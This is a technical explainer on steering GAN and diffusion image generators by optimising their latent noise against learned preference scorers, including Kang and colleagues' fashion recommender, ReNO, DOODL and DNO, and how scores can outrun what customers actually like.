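# Optimising a generator's latent code against a learned preference score, and how the result can depart from what the person wants

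## What is being searched, and what is it being judged by?

Latent-code optimisation steers a generative model, a program that has learned from many examples to produce new ones, towards an object that a second model predicts a particular person will like. Suppose an online shop knows that a customer has bought two pairs of brown ankle boots, some canvas trainers and a lot of grey knitwear. Its recommender system, the program that ranks the stock for each visitor, can pick out the shoes she is most likely to buy next. With an image generator attached, the system can also produce a picture of a shoe that nobody has made, alter it slightly in whatever direction raises her predicted interest, and repeat until the prediction stops rising. Kang, Fang and colleagues (2017), in *Visually-Aware Fashion Recommendation and Design with Generative Image Models*, built such a system from Amazon reviews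 of clothes and shoes, but could not test the designs on real customers.

The generator, G, takes a latent code z, a list of numbers, and returns an image, G(z). The preference scorer, S, takes an image and returns one number, an estimate of how much the customer will like it. The true preference, U, is what she would choose after seeing the shoe and considering it. Nobody observes U in full; the shop sees only traces of it in her past behaviour. Treating U as a function is an idealisation, since she may like a shoe on Monday and not on Friday. The search varies only z, keeping G and S fixed, to make S(G(z)) as large as possible, but the customer cares about U(G(z)). S is therefore a proxy, a measurable stand-in for U, and the method is useful only if codes that score well on S also score well on U.

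### From random numbers to a picture

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the kind of generator that Kang and colleagues used. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two neural networks that train against each other. The generator, G, takes a code, z, drawn at random from a simple distribution called the prior, and turns it into an image in a single pass. The discriminator, D, takes either a real image from the training set or a generated one, and outputs the probability that the image is real. Training alternates between adjusting D to tell real images from generated ones more accurately and adjusting G so that D makes more mistakes. With x as a real image and E as an average, D's updates raise E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))] and G's updates lower it. In theory, training ends when the generated images have exactly the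 same distribution as the real ones and D can do no better than output ½ for every image, but in practice engineers stop when the images look good enough. D is normally not used after training, since producing images takes only G (*Image Generation Models*, 2026).

The designers of a diffusion model add known amounts of random noise to training images, from faint grain to pure static, and train a network to predict that noise from the noisy image. To make a new image, the program starts from static and removes the predicted noise a little at a time. Coarse structure appears first and fine detail later, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) obtained high-quality images this way in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, drawing on ideas from thermodynamics. The program can add fresh noise at each step, and the final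 image then depends on all the noise used. It can also solve a deterministic equation that yields the same distribution of images, so that the starting noise alone determines the image. The deterministic method can cut the number of steps from 1000 to about 10, according to *Generative Models* (2026). The latent code z of a diffusion model is therefore either the starting noise or all the noise used during generation. Some diffusion models denoise a compressed version of the image, which is also called "latent" but is different from the latent code z.

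Searching over codes allows small steps, because there is always a code halfway between two others, and the picture it yields is often a plausible intermediate. A shop's catalogue has no shoe halfway between one item and the next. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved in a straight line from one code to another and printed the image at each step, the images changed from handwritten 1s to 5s. With a GAN or a diffusion model, a computer can therefore follow the instruction "a bit more like this".

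### How a scorer learns from choices

Few people could say that a shoe is worth 7.3 units of liking, but most can say which of two shoes they prefer. The standard way to train S therefore uses pairs, and the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of comparisons, connects the pairs to the scores:

P(i preferred to j) = σ(S(i) − S(j)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A gap of 1 gives about 73%, a gap of 2 about 88%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. For each recorded choice, with winner w and loser l, training assigns a penalty of −log σ(S(w) − S(l)) and adjusts the scorer's weights to reduce the total penalty. The penalty is about 0.31 when S scores the winner 1 higher than the loser, and about 1.31 when it scores the winner 1 lower. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on differences of reward, the usual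 word for the score in this literature.

Only differences between scores are therefore meaningful. Adding 100 to every score changes none of the predicted probabilities or penalties. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that, with enough comparisons, the estimated reward converges to the real one up to an additive constant, which remains unknown however much data the shop collects. A boot's score of 8 is meaningful only relative to another boot's score, such as 6. The shop also can't use scores to tell whether one customer will like her boot more than another will like his, because any general tendency of a customer towards high scores cancels in the subtraction. Kang and colleagues drop the term for this tendency from their model for that reason.

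Very large reward gaps are also somewhat suspect. A gap of 5 predicts that people will prefer the lower-scoring item in about seven of a thousand comparisons, and a gap of 8 predicts about one in three thousand, so the two are very hard to distinguish with a dataset of ordinary size. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models* therefore recommends comparing items with fairly similar rewards.

The penalty is summed only over recorded pairs, so if no pair contained a sandal, no choice about sandals affected the weights. The network still scores sandals, using what it learned from boots, and those scores look like any others. *From Approximation to Emergence* states that the choice of pairs determines which distinctions the model can learn. A generator can produce kinds of shoes that no customer has ever accepted or refused, which is one of several reasons a shoe can score highly without the customer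 liking it.

The formula also assumes, among other things, that people's preferences are transitive, that a single number determines them, and that it makes no difference who did the judging. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists these assumptions and adds that practice often violates them. For example, a customer might prefer the red boot to the brown for its colour, the brown to the black for its heel, and the black to the red for its price. No set of scores can represent her preferences, because red would have to score above brown, brown above black, and black above red. The training procedure will still return three scores, which will be some compromise, and will not report the contradiction.

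The preference pairs can come from explicit comparisons, in which someone looks at two images and says which is better, or from implicit feedback, such as clicks and purchases, which a company interprets as preference. Shops have plenty of implicit feedback, but its main defect is that it doesn't record what people rejected. Our customer bought the brown boots and didn't buy a couple of hundred thousand other items, but she never saw nearly all of those. Kang and colleagues therefore assume only that she prefers what she chose to what she did not, which is weaker than assuming she dislikes everything she didn't buy. They build each pair from a chosen item and an unchosen one drawn at random. Their Amazon data consisted of reviews, which they treated as signs of interest, so even an angry review would presumably have counted in the item's favour. They also had little data on each person, with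 about eight reviews per customer in a catalogue of nearly 235,000 items.

Explicit comparison removes the doubt about what the person saw, but it has drawbacks. Wu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* that paired judgements are slow and laborious to collect, and that the pairs may not include what the user would have liked best. They add that a choice between two good images, or two bad ones, may teach a model little.

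A system used at the Chinese company Alibaba falls between the two. *Sell It Before You Make It* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how a merchant types a description of a garment, sees a group of generated candidates side by side, and selects the ones worth offering for sale. Manufacture begins only once enough orders have come in. The unselected images are real refusals, because the merchant saw them. But the scorer learns what merchants select, so it can be accurate about their taste and still be only a proxy for the taste of the people who will wear the clothes. Shoppers' click-through and purchase rates were over 13% higher, in relative terms, for the generated items than for human-designed ones. This result is good for the business but is weaker evidence about the scorer, because the merchant also helped choose the items and because the preference data was used to train the generator,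 with no search over its codes.

### Two meanings of "black box"

People call a scorer a black box for two unrelated reasons, and the reason determines which search methods can be used. Often they mean that nobody can say why it gives the scores it gives, and "opaque" is a better word for that. In the system of Kang and colleagues, for example, a customer's taste is a list of fifty unlabelled numbers. Yet anyone who has the weights of such a scorer can calculate exactly how the score changes with each pixel of the image. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) specifies that both networks of a GAN are differentiable with respect to their inputs, so one can also calculate how each pixel changes with each entry of the code z. The chain rule combines the two into the gradient of S(G(z)), the direction in which a small change to the code raises the score fastest. One can follow this gradient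 without understanding the customer, shoes or S.

The other black box, a query-only scorer, returns only a number, perhaps because it runs on another company's server. If the code has a hundred entries, as it does in Kang and colleagues' generator, a searcher who wanted to estimate the gradient would have to nudge each entry in turn and query the scorer again, which takes a hundred extra queries for a single step. The customer is also query-only, since the shop can show her a shoe and ask what she thinks but can't compute a gradient from her judgement. She is also slow to answer, and her answers can change.

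### Goodhart's law and the meaning of drift

The suspicion that a proxy will fail once someone optimises for it predates these models, and its best-known statement comes from central banking. The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for ..." in "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience", a paper he gave at a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the proceedings in 1976, identifies the paper as the first reference to what became Goodhart's law.

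Two decades later, Hoskin (1996), in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*, gave the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". In *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), about the auditing of British universities, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the version most people now quote, that a measure "ceases to be a good measure" once it becomes a target. She had examination results in mind. The more everyone expects an upper-second degree, the less an employer can learn from it about the student who holds it.

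In both of those settings people adjust to the measure, banks and borrowers to a monetary target and students and universities to a grading target. In the shop's case, nobody has to respond. The scorer is fixed, the customer may not know about the search, and only z changes. If S still becomes a bad guide, the search alone must have caused this, by reaching images for which the earlier relationship between score and liking does not hold.

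"Drift" here means that separation, in which the score rises during the search by more than true preference does. (In machine learning, the word often means that the data or people's tastes have changed over time.) Only differences in score have meaning, so detecting drift requires comparing an image from the start of the search with a later one. Suppose the later shoe scores 3 points higher. The scorer then predicts that the customer would choose it over the first about 95% of the time. If customers shown both choose it 60% of the time, the search has improved the shoe, but by much less than the score indicates. If they choose it 40% of the time, the search has made the shoe worse. Over-optimisation is the stage at which further steps still raise S while U falls, and it can begin well before the later shoe becomes worse than the first.

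## How does gradient ascent turn a recommender's score into a new image?

The search over codes grew out of research into what individual units of a neural network respond to. A unit is a single number inside the network that rises or falls with the input. In a network that classifies photographs, each class has its own output unit, so one rises for candles and another for lawnmowers. Activation maximisation is the search for an input that drives a chosen unit as high as possible. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, compare it with experiments in which neuroscientists showed people many pictures while recording from single neurons. One neuron responded to the actress Halle Berry, whether the picture showed her face, her in costume or only her printed name.

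Anyone who has a network's weights can compute a picture that excites a particular unit instead of searching for one among existing pictures, and the computed picture can be more informative. Photographs of lawnmowers often contain grass, so a unit that responds to them might be responding to the lawnmower or to the grass. If a picture computed from scratch to excite the unit also contains grass, the grass probably contributes to the unit's activity.

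### From changing pixels to changing codes

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, credit the method to a 2009 report by Erhan and colleagues. They looked for the image I that maximises

S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²,

where S_c(I) is the network's score for class c, ‖I‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values, and λ sets how heavily extreme pixels count against the image. They began with a blank image, calculated how the score would change with each pixel, altered the pixels slightly in the direction that raised it, and repeated. Training a network uses much the same calculation, but training changes the weights, whereas here the weights stay fixed and the image changes. They maximised the score and not the probability that the network assigns to the class, because the probability depends on the scores of all the classes. A search can raise the probability of "candle"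 by making the picture less like everything else, without making it any more like a candle.

An unrestricted search over pixels tends to end in pictures that nobody can recognise. There are so many possible images that some excite a unit strongly without resembling anything, and Nguyen and colleagues call these "fooling" images. Earlier researchers had improved their pictures by adding rules by hand, such as blurring the image or penalising abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. Nguyen and colleagues replaced the rules with a generator and searched over its code. The gradient ran from the unit back through the image to the code, while the weights of both networks stayed fixed. The search could then reach only images that the generator could produce, and most of the results had natural colours and a coherent overall shape. A small penalty on the length of the code also helped, as did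 clipping each entry to a range based on the codes of real photographs.

When a generator draws realistic pictures, the realism might come entirely from the generator, and the pictures would then be poor evidence about the unit. To check this, Nguyen and colleagues trained three new classifiers, each on a thousand classes of ordinary photographs and a thousand classes of altered ones. They altered the photographs by shuffling their quarters for the first classifier, swapping their colour channels for the second and blurring them for the third. They then ran the search with the same generator as before, and the pictures for the altered classes came out cut up, wrongly coloured or blurred. The generator had been trained on ordinary photographs, but it drew unnatural pictures because the units responded to them. A generator therefore narrows the search but does not guarantee a natural result.

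They also found no correlation between how strongly a picture excited its unit and how recognisable it was, so they didn't use the activation to choose the number of steps, the step size or the penalty weight. Instead, they tried many settings and chose by eye the ones that gave the best-looking pictures.

A strange picture is useful to a researcher who wants to know what a unit responds to, but a shop has no use for a strange shoe, however high it scores. Kang and colleagues adapted the technique for shops by replacing the unit's activity with a customer's predicted liking, and called it preference maximisation.

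### One customer's score

Their scorer, DVBPR (short for deep visually-aware Bayesian personalised ranking), has two parts. A neural network, Φ, turns any product image into fifty numbers, and each customer, u, has fifty numbers of her own, θ_u. The score multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results:

S_u(image) = θ_u · Φ(image).

Suppose one of the fifty image numbers rose with heel height. A customer with a negative number in the same position would then have a lower score for high heels, other things being equal. Real entries need not have such clear meanings, because training adjusts them only to predict choices. All customers share Φ, so only the fifty numbers in θ_u distinguish one person's taste from another's. Kang and colleagues held back two of each customer's reviews to check the system, which left an average of about six for learning those fifty numbers.

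They used one of the two to measure accuracy, counting for each customer how often the scorer ranked the held-out item above items she had not reviewed. The proportion ranked correctly is the AUC (area under the curve), and random guessing gives 0.5. DVBPR reached 0.796, compared with 0.585 for ranking by popularity and 0.748 for the best earlier method. This was a real improvement, but the scorer still got about one comparison in five wrong. Many of the comparisons were probably easy, because the catalogue covered tops, bottoms and shoes for men and women. A scorer that had learned only that a customer buys women's shoes would get many of them right. The search compares one shoe with another, and an AUC pooled over all six categories doesn't show how accurate the scorer is at that.

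Kang and colleagues trained the generator on the same catalogue, drawing each of the latent code's 100 entries uniformly between −1 and 1. The generator also takes the category as input, so a request for women's shoes should produce women's shoes. According to the notes published with their source code, the scorer and the GAN each take about seven hours to train on a single graphics card. Neither needs retraining for a new request.

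A shop could instead build the customer's taste into the generator. Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Personalized Fashion Design*, feed a vector describing the user's style into the generator along with an image of a garment, and train it to draw something that goes with the garment and suits the user. Patron, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recommendations Beyond Catalogs*, train a diffusion-based system on users' past ratings of images to produce new ones that suit their taste. Both systems learn to match users' tastes during training, whereas Kang and colleagues run a new search for each customer and can continue it for as many steps as they like.

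### The discriminator's penalty

Kang and colleagues did not maximise the preference score alone. For a given customer and category, they looked for the code z that maximises

θ_u · Φ(Δ(G(z))) − η(D(G(z)) − 1)².

Here Δ enlarges the generator's image from 128 × 128 pixels to the 224 × 224 that the scorer requires. D is the discriminator, which was trained with squared errors in place of logarithms and kept after training for use here. The second term is zero when D outputs 1, its rating for an image that is certainly real, and it subtracts η points from the image's score when D outputs 0.

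The number η sets the weight of realism relative to preference. At η = 1, an image that the discriminator rates completely fake loses one point, so it still beats a perfectly realistic image if its preference score is more than one point higher. As Kang and colleagues raised η, the preference score fell, image quality rose, and diversity did not obviously change. They measured quality by the inception score, which is high when a separate image classifier can confidently assign each image to one class. They chose η = 1, where the generated images outscored the best catalogue items on preference and matched them on quality.

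The software company Adobe, where two of the researchers worked, sought a patent on the method. Adobe's *Deep generation of user-customized items*, which stems from a 2018 application, describes η as a way to decide when to give the customer a worse picture with a higher preference score. A fixed number is a strange way to make that choice, since picture quality might reasonably be part of what the customer likes or dislikes.

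### Following the gradient back to the code

Gradient ascent moves the code a small step along the gradient and repeats. Nothing in that procedure keeps the entries between −1 and 1, and the generator never received any others in training. One remedy is to clip an entry that reaches 1.3 back to 1. *Correction by Projection* (2018) describes a variant, stochastic clipping, that replaces the offending entry with a random value from the permitted range. Kang and colleagues avoided clipping by searching over a second list of 100 numbers, z′, and setting

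z = tanh(z′).

The function tanh maps 0 to 0, 1 to about 0.76 and 3 to about 0.995, and its output always lies strictly between −1 and 1. The entries of z′ can therefore take any value while those of z stay within that range.

Each step needs the gradient of the score with respect to z′. The chain rule builds it from the stages between the code and the score:

∇S = (1 − z²) ⊙ J_Gᵀ J_Δᵀ J_Φᵀ θ_u.

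Each J is a table of how every output of a stage changes with every input, the raised T turns the table on its side, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The calculation runs from right to left, from the score back to the code:

1. θ_u gives the change in the score for a small change in each of the fifty numbers that Φ produces.
2. Going back through Φ turns those fifty values into 150,528, one for each of the three colour values of every pixel in the 224 × 224 image.
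3. Enlargement works by copying pixels, so going back through Δ adds together the values that belong to copies of the same original pixel. That leaves 49,152 values for the 128 × 128 image.
4. Going back through G turns these into 100 values, one for each entry of z.
5. Multiplying each by 1 − z², the slope of tanh at that point, gives the gradient with respect to z′.

The discriminator's penalty has its own gradient, which the program finds by backpropagating through D and G. It equals 2η(1 − D) times the gradient of D, so it pushes the code towards more realistic images and weakens as D approaches 1. The program adds the two gradients, multiplies the total by a step size, adds the result to z′, and draws the new image.

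In a small example, the code has two entries, there is no penalty, and the score is 2z₁ − z₂ instead of the output of the whole chain of networks. z′ starts at (0, 0), so z = tanh(z′) is also (0, 0) and the score is 0. The score rises by 2 for each unit of z₁ and falls by 1 for each unit of z₂, and the slope of tanh at zero is 1, so the gradient with respect to z′ is (2, −1). A step size of 0.5 moves z′ to (1, −0.5), which gives z ≈ (0.76, −0.46) and a score of about 1.985. Without tanh, the same step would have given a score of 2.5.

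The slope of tanh is now 1 − 0.76² ≈ 0.42 for the first entry and 1 − 0.46² ≈ 0.79 for the second, so the next gradient is (0.84, −0.79) instead of (2, −1). The next step raises the score by only about 0.5.

| Steps taken | z′ | z | Score | Next gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | (2, −1) |
| 1 | (1, −0.5) | (0.76, −0.46) | 1.985 | (0.84, −0.79) |
| 2 | (1.42, −0.89) | (0.89, −0.71) | 2.49 | (0.42, −0.49) |

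The tanh function changes the direction of the search as well as its speed. At first z′₁ moves twice as far per step as z′₂, but after two steps z′₂ moves further, because z₁ is closer to its limit. The score keeps rising towards 3, its value at the corner z = (1, −1), but never reaches it.

The tanh substitution doesn't stop a long search with a real scorer from pushing most of the 100 entries close to 1 or −1. Such a code lies in a corner of the permitted range, where random draws almost never land. The chance that all 100 entries lie beyond 0.9 in either direction is one in 10¹⁰⁰, so the generator would not have been trained on codes like that.

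### Sixty-four starts and a weighted lottery

The score in the small example rises smoothly towards one corner, but the real objective has many local peaks. At a local peak, every small change to the code lowers the objective, even though a better code exists elsewhere. Gradient ascent stops at the first peak it reaches, so Kang and colleagues ran the search from 64 random codes and kept the result with the highest objective value. More starts could find a better image but would take longer.

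Kang and colleagues found the best few of the 64 images too alike for a shop that wants to show the customer several. In Adobe's example, a customer prefers red shirts to green and blue ones. The search tries many shades of red, and several of them outscore every green or blue shirt, so she sees only red shirts. Kang and colleagues instead drew the images at random, each with probability proportional to e^x, where x is the image's objective. An image one point above another is then about 2.7 times as likely to appear, and one three points above is about 20 times as likely. Leaving the penalty aside, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts the same odds for the customer's own choice between the two images.

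### What the search added to the score

Kang and colleagues compared the optimised images with the existing stock in 1,000 trials. Each trial used a random customer and a category in which that customer had reviewed an item. They averaged the preference scores of three images from each source.

| Source of the images | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Random catalogue items | −1.95 | 3.8 |
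| Images from random codes | −1.94 | 3.7 |
| Best-scoring catalogue items | 7.19 | 3.2 |
| Optimised images | 7.68 | 4.1 |

Images from random codes score almost the same as random catalogue items, so the scorer doesn't favour generated images in general. The optimised images score 6.8% higher than the best of the catalogue. That percentage means very little, because adding 100 to every score would shrink it to less than half a percent without changing any of the predictions. The difference of 0.49 is more informative, because if the scorer were right, a customer offered two items that far apart would choose the higher-scoring one about 62% of the time.

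Choosing from the catalogue accounts for most of the rise. The best catalogue items score 9.14 points above random ones, and the optimised images score 9.63 points above them, a further gain of 0.49. The top three items from an average category of about 39,000 are already highly selected, and the search had to improve on them with 64 starting points. If the 1,000 trials were independent, the gain would be about three standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance. But the standard deviation of 4.1 is about eight times the gain, so the catalogue may well have held the higher-scoring item for many customers.

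Adobe's patent includes pictures for a few customers, with the score under each, and presents the generated items' higher scores as "a clear preference by users", though no user had expressed a preference. The search was designed to raise S, so a high final S is evidence that the search worked, regardless of whether the customers would have liked the clothes.

### Starting from an existing item

A manufacturer who already makes a shoe may prefer a modified version to an entirely new design. Kang and colleagues therefore first look for a code whose image resembles the existing shoe. They again use gradients to search over z′, but now minimise the sum of the absolute differences between the generated image and a scaled-down photograph of the shoe. The result is similar to the original but seldom identical, since the generator may be unable to produce that exact shoe. The search for a higher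 preference score then starts from this code instead of a random one.

One experiment started with a T-shirt and a pair of women's trousers and optimised each for three customers. The scores rose substantially within fifty steps. The changes included new colours, longer sleeves and artificially worn fabric. The same trousers stayed long for one customer, became cropped for another and turned into shorts for the third. The objective has no term for resemblance to the original, so how closely the result resembles it depends on where the search begins and how long it runs.

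Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *GAN inversion and shifting*, explicitly limited how far the new image could differ from the original. They thought that the earlier objective gave too much weight to preference, and that the search added visual noise that raised the score without making the item more attractive. They also wanted better pictures, so they replaced the generator with ProGAN, a later design whose code has 512 entries. They retrained the scorer of Kang and colleagues.

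The method has two loops. The first finds a code for the seller's item by reducing both the squared difference between the pixels of the generated image and the photograph, and the difference between the activity that the two images cause inside a neural network. This second difference corresponds better to what people see as similar. After every step, the program rescales the code to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, as in a typical draw from the prior.

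The second loop keeps that code fixed and searches for eight shifts to add to it. Each shift begins as random numbers. At every step, the program clips each of its entries to between −0.4 and 0.4, adds the shift to the item's code, rescales the sum, draws the image and computes the customer's score. It then changes the shifts in the direction that raises the score. Another network predicts from each image which of the eight shifts produced it, and the objective rewards shifts that this network can distinguish, so the seller receives eight distinct suggestions. The procedure takes one or two minutes.

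To compare their system with the earlier one, Kumar and colleagues dropped the first loop and searched around random codes. The images had a mean score of 8.97, with a standard deviation of 3.55, which they report as 16.7% higher than the 7.68 of Kang and colleagues. The scores they list for the earlier method, including the standard deviations, match those published in 2017 to the rounding, so they presumably copied them. If so, the two means come from separately trained scorers, and the gap between them may reflect a difference in the scorers' scales rather than in preference.

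Their results for existing items are easier to interpret because they come from a single scorer. Modified versions of items that the customer had not chosen averaged 5.48, a gain of 7.31. Modified versions of items that she had chosen averaged 7.40, a gain of 5.64, so the chosen items had started at about 1.8. The search therefore ends at scores several points above those of the products that customers picked, where there is much less behaviour to check the scorer against.

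A seller usually needs one design for many buyers, and Kumar and colleagues also ran the search on the average score of a group. The gain fell to 4.37 for five customers and 3.77 for ten, then levelled off at a little over 3 for groups of fifty to 10,000. Some fall is unsurprising, since a change that suits one customer can put off another. The gain that remains for 10,000 people presumably reflects what the scorer has learned about widely shared taste.

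Kumar and colleagues chose the limit of 0.4, which they call the search radius, by raising it from 0.1 in steps of 0.05 and inspecting the images by eye. Above 0.4, the results tended to leave the original category; in their example, a shoe became a shirt. The limit applies to each of the 512 entries separately, so even at 0.4 a shift can be up to 40% as long as the code to which the program adds it.

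Kang and colleagues' generator takes the category as an input, which should prevent this kind of change. ProGAN takes only the code, and shoes and shirts occupy different regions of its latent space. The scorer scores both shirts and shoes, so if a shirt scores higher for this customer, a step towards it counts as an improvement. The seller wanted a better shoe, but no term in the objective required the result to be a shoe, and only the radius kept it near one. Even at a radius of 0.4, a few of the images bore no relation to the starting item.

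## What changes with a diffusion model, or with a scorer that returns only a number?

Kang and colleagues' GAN draws a picture in one pass through its network, whereas a diffusion model often takes 50. The search over codes still works, because the whole run is one fixed calculation. With x_T for the starting noise and x_0 for the finished image, the deterministic sampler computes

x_{t−1} = F_t(x_t), for t = T, T − 1, …, 1,

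where each F_t contains one pass through the network. The sampler that adds fresh noise, z_t, at every step is just as repeatable if the program stores that noise and reuses it. Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, therefore treat either sampler as a single map from noise to image. That map is G, and S(G(z)) has a gradient just as it did for the GAN.

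### The cost of a long chain

However, the gradient is much harder to compute. To send it back through a network, a program needs the intermediate results of every layer, which it normally keeps in memory from the forward pass. With fifty passes, it has to keep fifty sets of these results. *End-to-End Diffusion Latent Optimization Improves Classifier Guidance* (Wallace, Gokul and colleagues, 2023) puts the total at nearly a terabyte for the best diffusion models of the time, far more than a graphics card holds. The usual solution is checkpointing, in which the program stores only the noisy image at the start of each step and recomputes the rest when the gradient reaches that step. This saves memory but takes longer.

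The gradient can also become too small or too large, because the chain rule multiplies it by one table of derivatives per step. If each multiplication shrinks the gradient to 0.8 of its length, about 0.000014 of it is left after 50 steps, and the code barely moves. If each one stretches it by a factor of 1.2, the gradient becomes about 9,100 times as long, and a single update can move the code far from where it started.

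Classifier guidance, an older shortcut, avoids the long chain. At each step the program guesses the finished image from the current noisy one in a single jump, scores the guess, and nudges the noisy image in the direction that would raise the score. Early in the run the guess is poor, so the gradient is computed for an image unlike the one the program will eventually produce. Wallace and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "A kangaroo in a field", for which the one-jump guess looks little like the image that 50 steps produce.

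### From twenty minutes to twenty seconds

Wallace and colleagues wanted the gradient of the score of the finished image, and they believed that they were the first to optimise a diffusion model's noise in this way. Their method, DOODL (Direct Optimization of Diffusion Latents), saves memory with a sampler that can run backwards exactly. The sampler keeps two noisy images, x and y, which start out identical, and updates each with the network's output for the other:

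x′ = a·x + b·N(y), then y′ = a·y + b·N(x′),

where N is the network and a and b are known numbers. Anyone who has x′ and y′ can compute N(x′), solve the second equation for y, and then solve the first for x. (The sampler also mixes the two images slightly after each update, which is reversible too.) The program can therefore discard the earlier steps and rebuild each one when it needs it.

*DITTO* (2024), which applies noise optimisation to music, notes that the released DOODL code uses checkpointing with the two-image sampler and doesn't use the sampler's reversibility. This takes four times as many network calls as ordinary backpropagation. Running the sampler backwards to rebuild the intermediate states would save more memory but raise this to six times as many.

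After each update, DOODL rescales the noise to its original length, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A list of 10,000 draws from the standard normal distribution, the usual prior for a diffusion model, almost always has a length between 98 and 102, so the network was trained on almost no noise of length 80 or 120. DOODL also clips large gradient entries, adds a little fresh noise at each update, and averages the score over 16 random crops of the picture.

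The exact gradient brought little benefit with one kind of scorer, a network that predicts how attractive people will find an image. Wallace and colleagues asked people to compare DOODL's images with those from classifier guidance, and DOODL won 48% of 128 comparisons and lost 45%. They suggest that this scorer gives higher scores to vivid colours and contrast, which an approximate gradient can adjust well enough. They also noticed that DOODL was more prone to warp a picture's content.

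*D-Flow* (2024) extends the idea to flow models, in which a network gives a velocity at every point and time, and an image is where a point of noise ends up after following those velocities from time 0 to time 1. The deterministic sampler of a diffusion model is one example. D-Flow keeps the network fixed and looks for the starting point x(0) that minimises

L(x(1)) + R(x(0), u),

where L is a cost on the finished image, u is the velocity field and R is an optional penalty. Setting L to minus the preference score gives the shop's problem. Engineers can use the same recipe wherever they have a differentiable scorer. *Dflow-SUR* (2025) uses it for aerodynamic design, with a surrogate model in place of the customer. Because the gradient passes through the whole generator, *Dflow-SUR* describes the search as implicitly projecting designs onto the kind of data that the generator learned from.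 Each run yields one design, so an engineer who wants variety has to start again from different noise, as Kang and colleagues did with their 64 codes.

*ReNO* (Eyring, Karthik and colleagues, 2024) reports that D-Flow takes about 40 minutes per image. Its own method, Reward-based Noise Optimization, avoids the long chain of steps by using a one-step generator. Engineers make such a generator by distillation, training a student network to reproduce in a single pass roughly what a slower diffusion model does in many. The gradient then crosses the generator only once, as it does in a GAN, and is far less likely to vanish or explode.

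ReNO repeats the update

z ← z + η∇[λ₁S₁(G(z)) + … + λ₄S₄(G(z)) + 0.01·K(z)]

50 times, with momentum and a cap on the gradient's length, and keeps the highest-scoring image that it met on the way. Here η is the step size, the λs are weights, and K penalises noise of an unusual length:

K(z) = (d − 1) log‖z‖ − ‖z‖²/2,

where d is the number of entries in z and ‖z‖ is its length. Apart from a constant, K is the logarithm of the probability density of that length under the prior. Setting its derivative, (d − 1)/‖z‖ − ‖z‖, to zero shows that it peaks at ‖z‖ = √(d − 1), which is almost exactly 100 for 10,000 entries. A code of length 110 would lose 97 points of K, or 0.97 after the weight of 0.01. DOODL forces the length back after every update, whereas ReNO lets the search trade some length for score. Neither restricts the pattern of the noise. A code whose entries all equal 1 has a length of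 exactly 100 as well, and no random draw would ever look like it.

Three of the four scorers, ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2, were trained on people's choices between images. The fourth, CLIPScore, measures how well an image matches its prompt. Their scales differ greatly (most PickScores lie between 20 and 30, and most HPSv2 scores between 0.2 and 0.4), so the weights have to compensate. Eyring and colleagues chose weights that give ImageReward four times the influence of HPSv2 or CLIPScore and eight times that of PickScore.

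They use several scorers because an image that exploits a flaw in one may not score well on the others. When they maximised CLIPScore alone, the rating from a separate aesthetic predictor fell from 5.65 to 5.48, while maximising all four scorers together raised it to 5.70. They also left each scorer out of the optimisation in turn, and the score it gave still rose for between 74% and 98% of the images, depending on the scorer and the generator. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because HPSv2 and PickScore build on the same underlying image network and may well share its mistakes.

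ReNO takes 20 to 50 seconds per image on one A100, a data-centre graphics card. In a direct test with CLIPScore as the only scorer, ReNO raised the score by 0.12 in 10 seconds, while DOODL raised it by 0.03 in 20 minutes. The two methods ran on different generators, so the difference is not due to the search methods alone. Eyring and colleagues deliberately stop ReNO at 50 updates because they expect the noise with the highest possible score to yield an image that exploits the scorers.

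### Searching all of the noise

DOODL, D-Flow and ReNO change only the starting noise. Tang and colleagues use the sampler that adds noise at every step, and they optimise all of it. With 50 steps, their method, Direct Noise Optimization (DNO), has about fifty times as many numbers to adjust. The basic update is ordinary gradient ascent,

z_new = z_old + ℓ∇S(G(z_old)),

where ℓ is the step size and z now contains the starting noise and every later addition. Checkpointing keeps the memory to about 15 gigabytes with a simple scorer.

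They prove that a small enough step raises the average score. The proof assumes that S(G(z)) is smooth, in the sense that its gradients at two codes never differ by more than L times the distance between the codes. For any change δ to the code, this implies

S(G(z + δ)) ≥ S(G(z)) + ∇S·δ − (L/2)‖δ‖²,

where ∇S is the gradient with respect to z. The last term allows for the gradient changing along the way. Gradient ascent sets δ = ℓ∇S. Substituting this and averaging over random starting draws gives the theorem:

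average S after the step ≥ average S before it + (ℓ − ℓ²L/2) × average of ‖∇S‖².

The bracket is positive whenever ℓ is below 2/L. If L were 10, any step size under 0.2 would guarantee a gain, and 0.1 would give the largest guaranteed gain. Nobody knows L for a real scorer and generator, so people find a step size by trial. Tang and colleagues also ran their experiments with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each entry's step separately, but the theorem covers only the plain update.

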